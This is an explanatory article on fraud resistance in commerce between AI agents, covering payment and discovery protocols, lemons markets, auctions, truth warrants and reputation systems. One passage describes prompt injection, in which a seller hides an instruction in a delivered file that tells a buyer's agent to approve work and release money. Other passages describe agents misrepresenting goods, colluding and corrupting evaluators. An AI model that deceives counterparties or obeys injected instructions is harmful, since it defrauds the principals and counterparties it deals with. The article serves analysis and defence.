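# Fraud resistance in commerce and negotiation between AI agents

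## How agents trade with each other, and how one can cheat another

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that act on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. They search for goods, exchange messages with sellers, agree on terms and pay. The other side of a deal is the counterparty. In agent-to-agent commerce the counterparty also uses an agent, so two programs can complete a sale without a human reviewing it before payment. Fraud resistance means protecting an agent and its principal against counterparties who lie about what they sell, show false credentials or secretly work together.

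A program counts as an agent here only if it can take economic action, a criterion from *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026). A program that only explains a risk report is excluded, while a simple script with authority over a wallet may be included, because it can create or discharge an obligation. Software has long been able to make payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, argues that the program holding the money is new in that it reasons in open-ended language and relies on tools it has no grounds to trust, and an attacker can reach it with plain words.

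### One deal, stage by stage

Suppose a retailer needs 1,000 product descriptions translated into Polish, each reviewed by a second person. The retailer's agent finds a seller's agent it has never dealt with, and they agree on a price of $200. Doing the work honestly costs the seller $150, leaving a profit of $50. The seller could instead spend $20 on worthless output, fluent-looking text that nobody has checked and that may not match the originals, and make $180. Cheating therefore earns the seller $130 more, unless something stops the deal or the retailer later gets its money back.

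A deal begins when one agent finds another, and the main standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card", a file in a standard format that lists its abilities and its address. An agent that needs a job done looks through these cards and sends the task to the agent it picks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, more than 150 organisations back the standard, and companies already use it in production. That version added signed cards. A signature shows who published a card, but sellers write their own cards, so it doesn't show that a seller can do what its card claims, such as translate into Polish.

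A careful agent then investigates its counterparty. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would help by providing public registries. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), which compares ERC-8004 with A2A and three other protocols, describes three: one for identities, one for feedback and one for the verdicts of independent validators. Mao and colleagues' survey describes ERC-8004 as a set of spending limits, but this looks mistaken, since Gong also treats it as a registry standard. The proposal dates from August 2025 and was still a draft in mid-2026.

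The agents then bargain through A2A, which carries their offers and counter-offers but has no way to check whether the statements in them are true. When the seller is a shop with fixed prices, a checkout protocol replaces bargaining and lets an agent assemble and place an order in a standard form. OpenAI and Stripe built one such protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Another is the Universal Commerce Protocol, whose founding council members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined them in April 2026 (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026).

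Payment raises two separate problems: whether the agent has authority to pay, and how the money moves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses authority with mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Version 0.2 lets an agent buy while its principal is absent. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where a working group is still developing specifications from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard.

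Agents can pay each other with x402, a protocol that Coinbase developed. It uses a previously dormant web status code, 402 "Payment Required". The buyer's agent requests something, the seller's server responds with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature and settles the transfer on a blockchain, which takes about a second according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. Since July 2026, the protocol has been run by an independent foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026).

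When the seller delivers the 1,000 files, somebody has to decide whether they are any good. ERC-8183, another Ethereum draft, proposed in March 2026, gives that decision to a third party. Its basic unit is a "job", which a client opens and funds. A provider submits the work, and an evaluator's verdict ends the job. In the meantime the $200 sits in escrow, meaning a third party or a program holds the payment until agreed conditions are met. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found it in use on only one platform, Virtuals Protocol. Its proposers were responding to more than $3 million in sales between agents on that platform without any escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure.

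The protocols do least for disputes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but leaves the procedure for resolving a dispute out of scope. Ordinary x402 payments are irreversible. Coinbase's documentation says that the seller can choose to send a refund and that a future specification could add escrow. An optional extension, which Coinbase does not enable by default, has the seller's server sign both the offer and the receipt. A retailer that paid for its translations over x402 and received rubbish would have a full record of the payment but no way to reverse it. Orders through a checkout protocol are closer to ordinary retail, and Stripe's *Handle orders from agents* leaves refunds and disputes to the merchant.

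### How much agents already buy

Agents buy much less than the number of protocols suggests. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026, spread over 198.9 million transactions averaging about 26 cents. Hodge then excluded addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which removed about half the money. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The tests classify an address that repeatedly pays the same price as a script, so they may miss agents that do a single job. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower adjusted total for x402, about $15.0 million, and about $25,000 for a rival, the Machine Payments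 Protocol, in the first weeks after its March 2026 launch.

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2025 and had dropped it by 4 March 2026, Vaughn reports on the news site Forkast. OpenAI then turned to product discovery and apps within ChatGPT. Most merchants with such apps appear to send buyers to their own sites to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*.

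Companies have still kept building agents and standards for this trade. *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September 2026 that new shopping and merchant agents had arrived. *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by October, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the customer-service company Sierra were among the firms developing another open standard, for dealings between personal agents and businesses. Because so little money passes between agents yet, there cannot be much of a record of real losses, and claims about fraud in this trade have to rely on experiments, theory and older markets.

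### Misrepresentation, false credentials and collusion

Misrepresentation is making a false or misleading statement of fact about goods, services or oneself to win a deal. The seller's agent commits it by writing that a second person will review every translation when the seller employs no reviewers. A true statement can also mislead. For example, an agent could truthfully write "Our reviewers all hold university degrees" when those degrees are in chemistry and none of the reviewers will see the order.

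The seller uses false credentials to make it look as though somebody else has vouched for it. It might show a translators' association certificate that belongs to another firm, copy the agent card of a well-known agency, or display a hundred good ratings from customers it invented. Inventing customers is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities.

Collusion is secret or tacit coordination between parties who are supposed to act independently. If the retailer's agent asks three translation agents for quotes, all three may hold out for $200 even though any of them would have taken $160 if they were really competing. Or the seller may secretly control the evaluator who decides whether the work deserves payment. Mao and colleagues list four ways to corrupt an evaluator: bribing it, flooding the pool of candidates with fake ones, running the evaluator and the seller as one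 business, or jumping the queue when the platform assigns the job. These attacks are plausible more than documented. In their survey, Mao and colleagues class this route among their more speculative ones, and the only direct support they cite for it is the protocols' own documents.

Buyers can also cheat. The retailer's agent could receive good translations, report them as worthless and demand the $200 back, or place an order that its principal never authorised. Any protection that makes refunds easier for honest buyers also makes false refund claims easier.

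### Bluffing is not fraud

Many false statements in a negotiation are lawful. Suppose the retailer would pay up to $250 for the translations. This is its reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Its agent writes that $180 is the limit. The seller would break even at $150, but its agent answers that it cannot go below $220. Both statements are false, but in most places neither is fraud. Fraud generally requires a false statement of material fact on which the other side reasonably relies, and experienced negotiators do not rely on each other's stated limits. A comment on Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct treats a party's price estimates and its statements about what settlement it would accept the same way.

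But a slightly different bluff can be grounds for a lawsuit. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to push up the rent. A buyer who says "I will not pay more than $180" is stating an intention, but one who says "Another seller has offered me $180" is making a factual claim.

Bluffing and cheating also do different economic damage. An honest deal creates $100 of value, the gap between the retailer's $250 and the seller's $150. Bluffing affects only how the two sides split that value or, if both overdo it, whether they trade at all. When the seller delivers rubbish, the retailer loses $200 and the seller gains $180, leaving them $20 worse off together than if they had not traded. An agent that refuses to say anything untrue gives up a tactic its counterparty may lawfully use, but one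 allowed to bluff about anything will eventually invent a rival offer.

### What the buyer cannot see

Fraud depends on something the buyer cannot observe. Economists separate hidden information, which exists before the deal, from hidden action, which takes place after it. In this case, the hidden information is whether the seller has any Polish reviewers, and the hidden action is whether it sends them the files once it has the order. Even a fully competent seller still faces the choice between $50 and $180. A genuine certificate helps the buyer choose a seller, but it doesn't stop a certified seller from skipping the work.

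How soon a buyer can judge quality depends on the good. Economists call something a search good if the buyer can judge it before purchase, an experience good if use reveals its quality, and a credence good if the buyer cannot judge it even after receiving it. The translation order has elements of all three. The retailer's agent can inspect the price and a sample file in advance, and the retailer will learn of bad Polish when Polish customers complain. But the retailer may never learn that the second review was skipped, because a correct text reads the same whether or not anyone checked it, so a seller looking for something to leave out will start with that review.

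George Akerlof showed in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using the example of second-hand cars, that hidden information can destroy a market in which honest trade would benefit everyone. In the translation deal, checked translations are worth $250 to the retailer and rubbish is worth nothing. If half of all sellers are honest and the agent cannot tell which, an order is worth $125 on average, and a sensible buyer offers no more than that. Honest sellers have costs of $150, so they leave. Only cheats remain, so an order is worth nothing and the buyers leave too.

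More generally, if a share *h* of sellers is honest, the retailer can afford to pay at most $250 × *h*. Honest sellers stay only if they get at least $150, so *h* must be at least 60%. At the agreed price of $200, the threshold is 80%, so the retailer expects to lose money on the order if more than one seller in five cheats. Economists call it adverse selection when the price buyers are willing to offer drives out the sellers they want.

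### When both sides are language models

Akerlof's argument doesn't depend on software, but software changes the numbers that go into it. An ordinary translation agency has a street address, a bank account and a reputation to lose. A new wallet address costs almost nothing and, as Mao and colleagues point out, carries no information about its holder's abilities or authority. A seller can take the $200, deliver a worthless translation and return within the hour under a new identity. It can also return as fifty different sellers, which lowers the share of honest sellers in the market even though no new cheats have joined.

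Speed makes this worse, because a cheating agent that collects payment in a second can sell the same worthless product to a thousand retailers before anyone at the first one starts investigating. Hodge notes that nobody reviews an x402 payment between the agent's signature and the settlement, so there is no stage at which to apply a safeguard such as a hold or a confirmation step. The payments are also too small to trigger most limits on value and too numerous for limits on count, which were set for human customers.

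An agent can also exploit another through persuasion. A language model can write a fluent sales pitch for every customer at almost no cost, and the model that receives it may be swayed by an opening price or a clever framing that an experienced purchasing manager would ignore. Mao and colleagues include this in their list of attacks. They also warn that many agents run on the same few underlying models, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on many others.

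Language-model agents have a weakness with no real human counterpart. They receive their principal's orders and their counterparty's messages in the same form, as text, and do not reliably keep them apart. A seller can exploit this with prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a quotation or a delivered file. The instruction might tell the buyer's agent to approve the work and release the money, and the agent may obey. The seller then does not need to deceive the agent about the translations. Mao and colleagues cite experiments in which one compromised agent passed such an instruction to others, which passed it on in turn. To guard against this danger, AP2's specification treats a language-model agent as "a potential attacker" in any transaction and requires conventional, predictable code to do the checking.

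Mao and colleagues drew on 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports to identify twelve routes by which a failure in one part of such a system harms another. They consider the most pressing routes to be those that turn a public message, a tool or a software component directly into an authorised payment. They rank collusion over escrow lower, as a slower threat that is often harder to detect. None of the protocols they compared covers every area they examined, from the agent's integrity to market manipulation and legal compliance.

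### Six views of where protection should come from

People who build and study these markets disagree about how to remove the $130 advantage of cheating. Mechanism designers, who design rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome, would make a lie cost more than it earns, for example by having the seller put down a deposit that it loses if a claim proves false. Supporters of reputation systems want orders to go to sellers with good reports from past customers, so that a cheat loses future sales. Supporters of identity checks would require an agent to prove who stands behind it and what it is authorized to do before anyone deals with it. Advocates of escrow would withhold the $200 from the seller until a person or program confirms that the translations are good. Some AI developers prefer to train agents not to lie when they sell and not to believe claims too readily when they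 buy. Supporters of liability want the law to settle who pays for the loss, because they expect whoever has to pay to work to prevent it.

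## Making lying unprofitable through the rules of trade

Mechanism designers start from the $130 that the translation seller gains by cheating and ignore the seller's character. A buyer's agent is unlikely to be able to judge character anyway, because the seller's program may be an hour old, its owner can rewrite its instructions between orders, and a dishonest program can claim to be honest as easily as an honest one can. If the rules make honesty most profitable, the buyer only needs to know that the seller wants money. Such rules apply to new and established sellers alike, and they can deter fraud before anyone has been defrauded.

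Economists call a set of rules incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting its private information truthfully. In the stronger version, truthful reporting is best whatever the other parties do. In the weaker (Bayesian) version, it is best for a party that expects the others to be truthful too.

### An auction that rewards honest bids

The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, meets the stronger standard. In its usual form, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The retailer is buying, so its agent would run the auction in reverse. Sellers submit sealed bids for the translation job, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid.

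Suppose three honest sellers have costs of $150, $165 and $190, and each bids its cost. The first wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of $165, and earns $15. It would have been paid the same $165 if it had bid $160, and it would have lost the job if it had bid $170. The second seller could win by bidding $140, but it would then be paid $150 for work that costs it $165. Misstating its cost never helps a seller, because its own bid affects only whether it wins, and its rivals' bids set the price. A principal can therefore tell its agent to bid what the job costs, instead of giving it a page of negotiating tactics.

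Few trades use such an auction, but the revelation principle connects it to all the others. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) sketch the proof in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. It starts with any bargaining game in equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. It then adds an intermediary that asks both sides in confidence for their true values, works out the bluff each would have made in the original game, and makes it for them. If a party could gain by lying to the intermediary, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which equilibrium rules out. Every equilibrium of every haggling procedure therefore has an honest equivalent with the same outcome, so a designer who wants to know what bargaining can achieve need only search the honest mechanisms. The proof assumes that the intermediary keeps these values secret,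 so an agent that reveals its $250 limit to a platform has to trust the platform not to pass it to the seller.

### What honest bargaining costs

The auction works because sellers compete. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when one buyer faces one seller over a single indivisible good, no procedure in which both sides play equilibrium strategies can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. In their model, each side knows its own value for the good and regards the other's as an independent draw from a known range, in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, both sides are neutral towards risk, either can walk away, and no outsider puts in money. By the revelation principle, the result covers every bargaining protocol, including free conversation.

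Their worked example spreads both values evenly between 0 and 1. In the translation market, the seller's cost and the retailer's value might each be spread evenly between $100 and $300. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute an average of at least $33 per negotiation, which equals the two sides' average combined gain per negotiation. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the retailer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $50.

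A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for more than its cost and the buyer offers less than its limit. A seller with a cost of $150 asks for about $183, a retailer with a limit of $250 offers about $217, and they trade at $200, the price in the running example. But if the seller's cost is $170 and the retailer's limit is $200, the seller asks for about $197, the retailer offers about $183, and they miss a deal that would have gained them $30 in total. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still collect 84% of the possible gains.

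A fixed price is cruder but comes fairly close. If a platform sets the price at $200 and lets each side accept or refuse, neither side can change the price by bluffing, so neither has a reason to bluff. In this example, the fixed price achieves 75% of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A platform that sets the terms to maximise its own profit loses more of the gains, because in the same example it allows a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $100.

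The theorem depends on the assumption that each side's value for the good is independent of its wealth. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found cases where fully efficient trade is possible, but wealth should hardly matter on a $200 order between firms. A bigger worry is that traders may not behave as the theory requires. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five language models, since overtaken by newer ones, play a six-round version of the midpoint game with messages attached. In theory, a side that knows both limits should take most of the gain from an opponent that knows only a range. The reverse happened with all five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 70% of the gain. The value ranges in those games never overlapped, so a deal always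 made sense and the impossibility theorem did not apply. The result still counts against designing rules on the assumption that agents will find the equilibrium. Rules like the second-price auction are safer in this respect, because an agent can follow the best strategy without predicting what others will do.

All of this concerns private values. The impossibility theorem is about bluffing over a reservation price, and it doesn't show that false statements of fact are unavoidable. An auction that prevents bluffing can still reward fraud. A seller who plans to deliver rubbish at a true cost of $20 can truthfully bid $20, beat the three honest sellers, receive $150 and earn $130. The fraudulent seller wins because the auction elicits the true cost of whatever each seller intends to deliver. To prevent this, the rules must also cover the seller's statements about the goods.

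### Why talk alone carries little

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, don't bind the sender and can't be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver needs to know, but whose preferences about the receiver's action differ somewhat from the receiver's own. Receivers can't trust exact claims in this setting, because if they did, every sender would shift its figure a little in its own favour. The sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and these ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

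In a standard numerical version, quality runs from 0 to 100, all levels are equally likely, and the seller wants the buyer to act as if quality were 5 points higher than it is. At most, the seller can then credibly tell the buyer which of three ranges the quality falls in: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. If the seller wants the buyer to act as if quality were 25 or more points higher than it is, the seller's claims convey no information.

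The translation seller is in that last position. It wants the retailer to believe it has Polish reviewers whether or not it does, so it will say so either way, and the retailer learns nothing from the claim. Talk is still useful where the two sides' interests coincide. If the seller asks which file format the retailer needs, the retailer has every reason to answer truthfully.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders who can lie but face a cost for doing so, for example because of random audits with penalties. The cost rises disproportionately with the size of the lie. Almost every sender in the model still exaggerates. Receivers know this and discount what they hear, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. Exaggeration shrinks towards zero as the cost of lying rises, but senders with the best information to report bunch together at the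 highest claims however high the cost. This gives designers of agent markets a reason to attach penalties to yes-or-no claims, such as "a second person reviewed every text", rather than to claims of degree, such as "high quality".

### Putting money behind a claim

Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal*, suggested warrants as a remedy for false advertising on social media, and Van Alstyne (2022), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, worked out the economics. A warrant is money that someone deposits for a limited time to back a particular claim they are making. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can pay a fee to challenge it, and a randomly chosen jury decides. A successful challenger takes the deposit. If nobody challenges the claim, or the jury upholds it, the claimant gets the deposit back.

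Suppose the translation seller stakes $60 on the second review, and a false claim has an even chance of exposure. An honest seller gets its $60 back, while a cheat expects to lose $30. Because the deposit costs a cheat more, posting it can give the buyer evidence of honesty that a mere claim can't. Economists call this a costly signal. If the difference in cost is large enough, only honest sellers post the stake, so a buyer can tell them apart from cheats, a result known as a separating equilibrium. A missing stake then suggests dishonesty, since an honest seller has little reason to withhold it. Product guarantees have long worked in much the same way.

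The stake is also tied to the claim rather than the seller's name, so a cheat has to deposit another $60 under each new identity.

Van Alstyne says that warranting a true claim costs nothing, which is only roughly right. At 10% annual interest, tying up $60 for a month costs about 49 cents, but a seller with 1,000 open orders needs $60,000 in cash. Stakes therefore shut out honest sellers who are poor, while a rich cheat can afford to try. In the 2020 proposal, Van Alstyne answers that someone with little money could have the claim checked in advance and let investors underwrite the pledge. That would work for existing facts, such as whether the seller employs Polish reviewers, but it is less convincing for promises. Nobody can check in advance whether those reviewers will see this order, so the underwriter takes on the risk the retailer wanted to avoid, and will charge for it.

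### How large the stake has to be

An honest seller earns $50 on the order. A cheat earns $180, but with probability *p* it loses its stake *S* and has to pay back a refund *R*. Here *p* covers the whole chain: the buyer notices, complains and wins. The cheat's expected profit is $180 − *p*(*S* + *R*), so honesty pays at least as well when

*p*(*S* + *R*) ≥ $130.

With a full refund of $200 and *p* = 0.5, the sum at risk has to be $260, so the stake must be at least $60. At *p* = 0.65 the refund alone is enough. But the refund counts only if somebody can recover it. An ordinary x402 payment is irreversible, so the stake must cover the whole sum at risk.

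| Chance that cheating is exposed | Stake needed with a $200 refund | Stake needed if the payment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,100 | $1,300 |
| 20% | $450 | $650 |
| 50% | $60 | $260 |
| 65% | none | $200 |
| 100% | none | $130 |

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which cheating has to lose money. For the translation order, this raises the required stake from $260 to $360 when *p* = 0.5. The extra $100 isn't needed to make honesty the better choice, as the paper's experiment illustrates. In the experiment, a seller could make a good product for 6 or a poor one for 2, and sell either at 12 with a warrant. The strict test requires a stake above 10, but the experiment used 8. At that stake, a warranted lie still made a profit of 2, but a warranted true claim made 6, so a sensible seller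 would not warrant a lie.

Under the same payoffs, lying without a warrant was the most profitable option, with a payoff of 8, provided someone bought the product. Voluntary warrants therefore deter lying only if buyers avoid unwarranted claims or pay less for them. A principal could forbid its agent to buy on unwarranted claims, but it would then lose honest sellers who cannot afford the stake.

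Human buyers responded to warrants. In the experiment, 250 people in the United States bought from automated sellers for up to seven rounds, in a market with either ratings alone or ratings and optional warrants. Sellers could change their brand name for free. Warranted products made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner. The paper also reports that warrants were nearly twice as effective as reputation at raising sales, but that compares having a warrant with having one more net positive rating, so the ratio means little. A perfect judge settled every challenge, which set *p* to 1 for any buyer who complained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that buyers value warrants, but it did not test how well warrants work when the checking is poor. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that warrants also reduced deception when language models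 were both the buyers and the sellers.

Outside such an experiment, nobody knows *p* in advance. Van Alstyne suggests finding the right stake by trial, raising a firm's deposit until it stops lying. If agents can discard their identities, a platform would have to raise the deposit for a whole category of claims, because it could not recognize repeat offenders.

### False challenges and half-truths

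A stake also gives dishonest buyers a reason to challenge good work. Suppose the retailer receives good translations and challenges the seller anyway. If it wins, it collects the $60 stake and the $200 refund, and keeps the files. If the judge wrongly sides with the buyer one time in ten, a false challenge is worth $26 on average, so a fee slightly above $26 makes it unprofitable. A buyer who was cheated and expects to win nine times in ten would still find a challenge worthwhile.

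Other designs make the challenger risk more. In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), anyone disputing a claim must post a bond as large as the one backing it. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) makes such a bond optional and notes that it raises the expected cost of a challenge, which makes the condition for keeping the other side honest harder to meet. Buyers with a good case but weak evidence will not challenge, which lowers *p* and raises the stake that sellers must post.

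Some false challenges will succeed whatever the fee, through error or spite, and honest sellers bear the cost. If false challenges succeed against a share *e* of an honest seller's orders, the condition becomes (*p* − *e*)(*S* + *R*) ≥ $130. With *p* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, the necessary stake rises from $60 to $125, and the honest seller's expected profit falls from $50 to $17.50. Once *e* passes about 14%, no stake works at this price, because any stake large enough to deter cheats makes honest sellers lose money too. The case for stakes therefore depends on the quality of the judge, and the think tank AEI objects that credible arbiters are expensive and come under pressure once their verdicts matter.

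The right pledge is harder to set for claims that are true but misleading. The seller could stake its $60 on the true but irrelevant claim that its reviewers hold university degrees. Van Alstyne would have the jury return half the pledge for a claim that is half true. But if the half-truth wins the order as well as the lie would, the sum at risk must double to deter it, from $260 to $520 at even odds of exposure. A buyer's agent can avoid some of this by writing the claim it wants the seller to warrant, instead of accepting the seller's wording.

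The stake needed to deter cheating is largest when cheating is hardest to detect. Suppose a seller can save $40 of its $150 cost by skipping only the second review. The omission rarely shows, so the chance of exposure, *p*, may be 2%. The seller then has to have $2,000 at risk, which with a full refund means a stake of $1,800 on a $200 order. Few honest sellers would accept that, and if *p* is zero, no stake is large enough to deter cheating.

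### When one trader can pose as several

A mechanism proven to make honesty the best strategy can still fail when participants can easily create extra identities. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied auctions that sell several goods at once and accept bids on bundles. The standard truthful design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, extends the second-price auction by charging each winner the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

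In their example, two goods are for sale. The first bidder values each at $7 and the pair at $14. The second wants only the pair, at $12. If the first bidder bids honestly under one name, it wins both goods and pays $12, the value its rival forgoes. If it instead enters under two names, each bidding $7 for one good, the mechanism treats them as unrelated bidders, and every bid looks sincere to the auctioneer. Without the first name, the best outcome for the others would be worth $12, with the pair going to the rival. With it, the others get $7, the value of the second name's good. The first name therefore pays the $5 difference, and so does the second. The bidder gets the same two goods for $10.

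Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind, whatever its payment rule, can both make honest bidding under a single name the best strategy and always give the goods to those who value them most. They also found conditions under which the truthful mechanism stays safe, such as when the goods are identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The mechanism is also safe for a single translation job, since an extra bid from the same seller can only lower what that seller receives. The danger arises with bundles whose parts are worth more together, such as translation, layout and publication bought as a package.

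Warrants are also vulnerable to free identities, even though every new identity needs its own deposit. If the stake goes to whoever first proves a claim false, a cheating seller can use a second identity to challenge itself. For example, when payment is irreversible and a lie has a 50% chance of being exposed, a $260 stake should be just enough to deter lying. But the seller can deliver something worthless, expose its own lie, pay a fee of about $26 and collect its own $260. It ends up with $154, three times what it would have earned honestly. The *Truth Warrants* marketplace prevents this by paying the stake only to the buyer who placed the order, but it loses outside challengers who might have noticed what the buyer missed.

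## Judging agents by their past conduct

A seller that expects more orders has something to lose even if it has posted no stake, because buyers anywhere who read reports that it has cheated can refuse to deal with it. They don't have to go to court, which matters when the retailer is in Ohio and the seller's program runs in Singapore, because $200 would hardly pay for an hour of a lawyer's time in either place. The reports also warn buyers about sellers who are honest but bad at the work.

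### When future orders outweigh one fraud

An honest seller earns $50 on each translation order. Suppose it gives the next order a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. The weight combines the chance that another order comes with the cost of waiting for the money. Staying honest is then worth 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² + …, which adds up to 50/(1 − *d*). A cheat earns $180 once and, if every buyer hears about it, nothing afterwards. Honesty pays at least as well when

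50/(1 − *d*) ≥ 180, which means *d* ≥ 0.72.

If orders come weekly, interest hardly matters and *d* is roughly the chance of another order. If that chance is 72%, the seller can expect about 2.6 more orders after the current one. Many ordinary trading relationships meet that condition, but a one-off job or the last order of a seller about to close does not.

The condition also depends on buyers sharing what they know. Suppose instead that only the cheated retailer remembers, and that a hundred retailers are equally likely to place each order. Cheating one of them puts 1% of future business at risk, so honesty is more profitable only if the seller expects at least 260 further orders. *Network Economics*, lecture notes by Loiseau (2016), gives a general version in its summary of *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma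 with a shared record, the weight players must give the future to sustain cooperation is one half, however many players there are. If players remember only their own dealings, the required weight approaches one as the group grows.

Buyers also have to notice the fraud. If they discover it with probability *p*, the condition becomes *d* ≥ 130/(130 + 50*p*), or 0.84 when they discover half of all frauds. Skipping the second review is much harder to deter. It saves the seller only $40, but the chance of exposure is just 2%, so the seller must expect about 40 further orders for honesty to be more profitable. Stakes are also less effective when fraud is hard to detect, but reputation can still deter a seller who expects enough future orders, without tying up any cash.

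### What a new name has to cost

Suppose now that the seller can replace its name after a fraud, which computer scientists call whitewashing. If a new name costs *F* dollars and buyers treat newcomers like anyone else, a cheat earns $180 − *F* on every order, while an honest seller earns $50. Cheating is therefore more profitable whenever a new name costs less than $130, and a new wallet address costs far less than that. Valuing future orders no longer deters the seller from fraud, because a cheat can expect as many of them as an honest seller.

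Buyers can make a new name more expensive by treating newcomers badly, for example by paying a new seller less for its first order and the full $200 after that. With *d* at 0.9, the discount has to be about $144, slightly more than $130 because the cheat doesn't pay it until its next order. The newcomer gets $56 for work that costs $150. An honest seller loses $94 once and earns it back over the next two orders, while a cheat has to accept the discount again after every fraud.

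Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe this convention as newcomers paying their dues. In their model, players from a large population are repeatedly paired at random. Players have finite lives, can change their names freely and occasionally make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the one in which newcomers pay dues. A market where agents can change names freely therefore cannot deter cheating through reputation alone unless it treats newcomers less favorably.

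Two measures could discourage sellers from cheating buyers and returning under a new name. One is an entry fee, which lets buyers trust newcomers immediately but excludes honest sellers who don't expect enough business to recover it. At $130, the fee excludes anyone expecting fewer than three orders. The other is for an issuer to give each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced. The pseudonym can still hide the person's identity from buyers, but someone has to check that the same person hasn't applied before.

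### What a good name was worth on eBay

The best evidence on the value of an established name comes from human traders. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood (2006) had an established dealer in vintage postcards sell matched lots under his usual name and under new names he controlled. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more when he used his usual name. In a smaller experiment with new sellers, one or two negative reports did not measurably change what buyers would pay.

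On a $200 order, 8.1% is about $16. If changing names cost the translation seller that much on every later order, it would need to expect eight further orders before the loss outweighed the $130 gain from cheating. The actual number would be higher, because the loss would shrink as the new name became established. Postcards may also be a poor guide to translations, because a photograph shows a buyer much of what a postcard is like.

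Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers over time and found a larger penalty for negative reports. Sellers' sales grew by about 5% a week before their first negative report and shrank by about 8% a week afterwards. Later negative reports arrived faster and did less harm. The two studies are compatible if a first negative report hurts mainly sellers who had a good record. However, Cabral and Hortaçsu could not assign negative reports at random, so part of the fall may be due to the problems buyers reported rather than the reports themselves.

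They also found that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more complaints than usual just before leaving. Some of these sellers may have been exploiting their good reputations once *d* had fallen to zero, but a business failing for other reasons would show the same pattern.

### Turning reports into a score

A buyer's agent needs a rule for converting a list of reports into a decision. One of the simplest is the Beta reputation score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. It treats a seller as having some fixed but unknown chance of delivering properly, and begins by regarding every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each report then shifts those odds by Bayes's rule. After *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the result is a Beta distribution, whose average serves as the score:

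score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

A seller with no reports scores 50%. Three good reports bring it to 80%, the chance of honest delivery at which the retailer breaks even on a $200 order. A seller with one bad report needs seven good ones to reach 80%. The spread of the distribution shows how certain the score is, which the average alone does not. A score of 80% from three reports is much less certain than the same score from three hundred.

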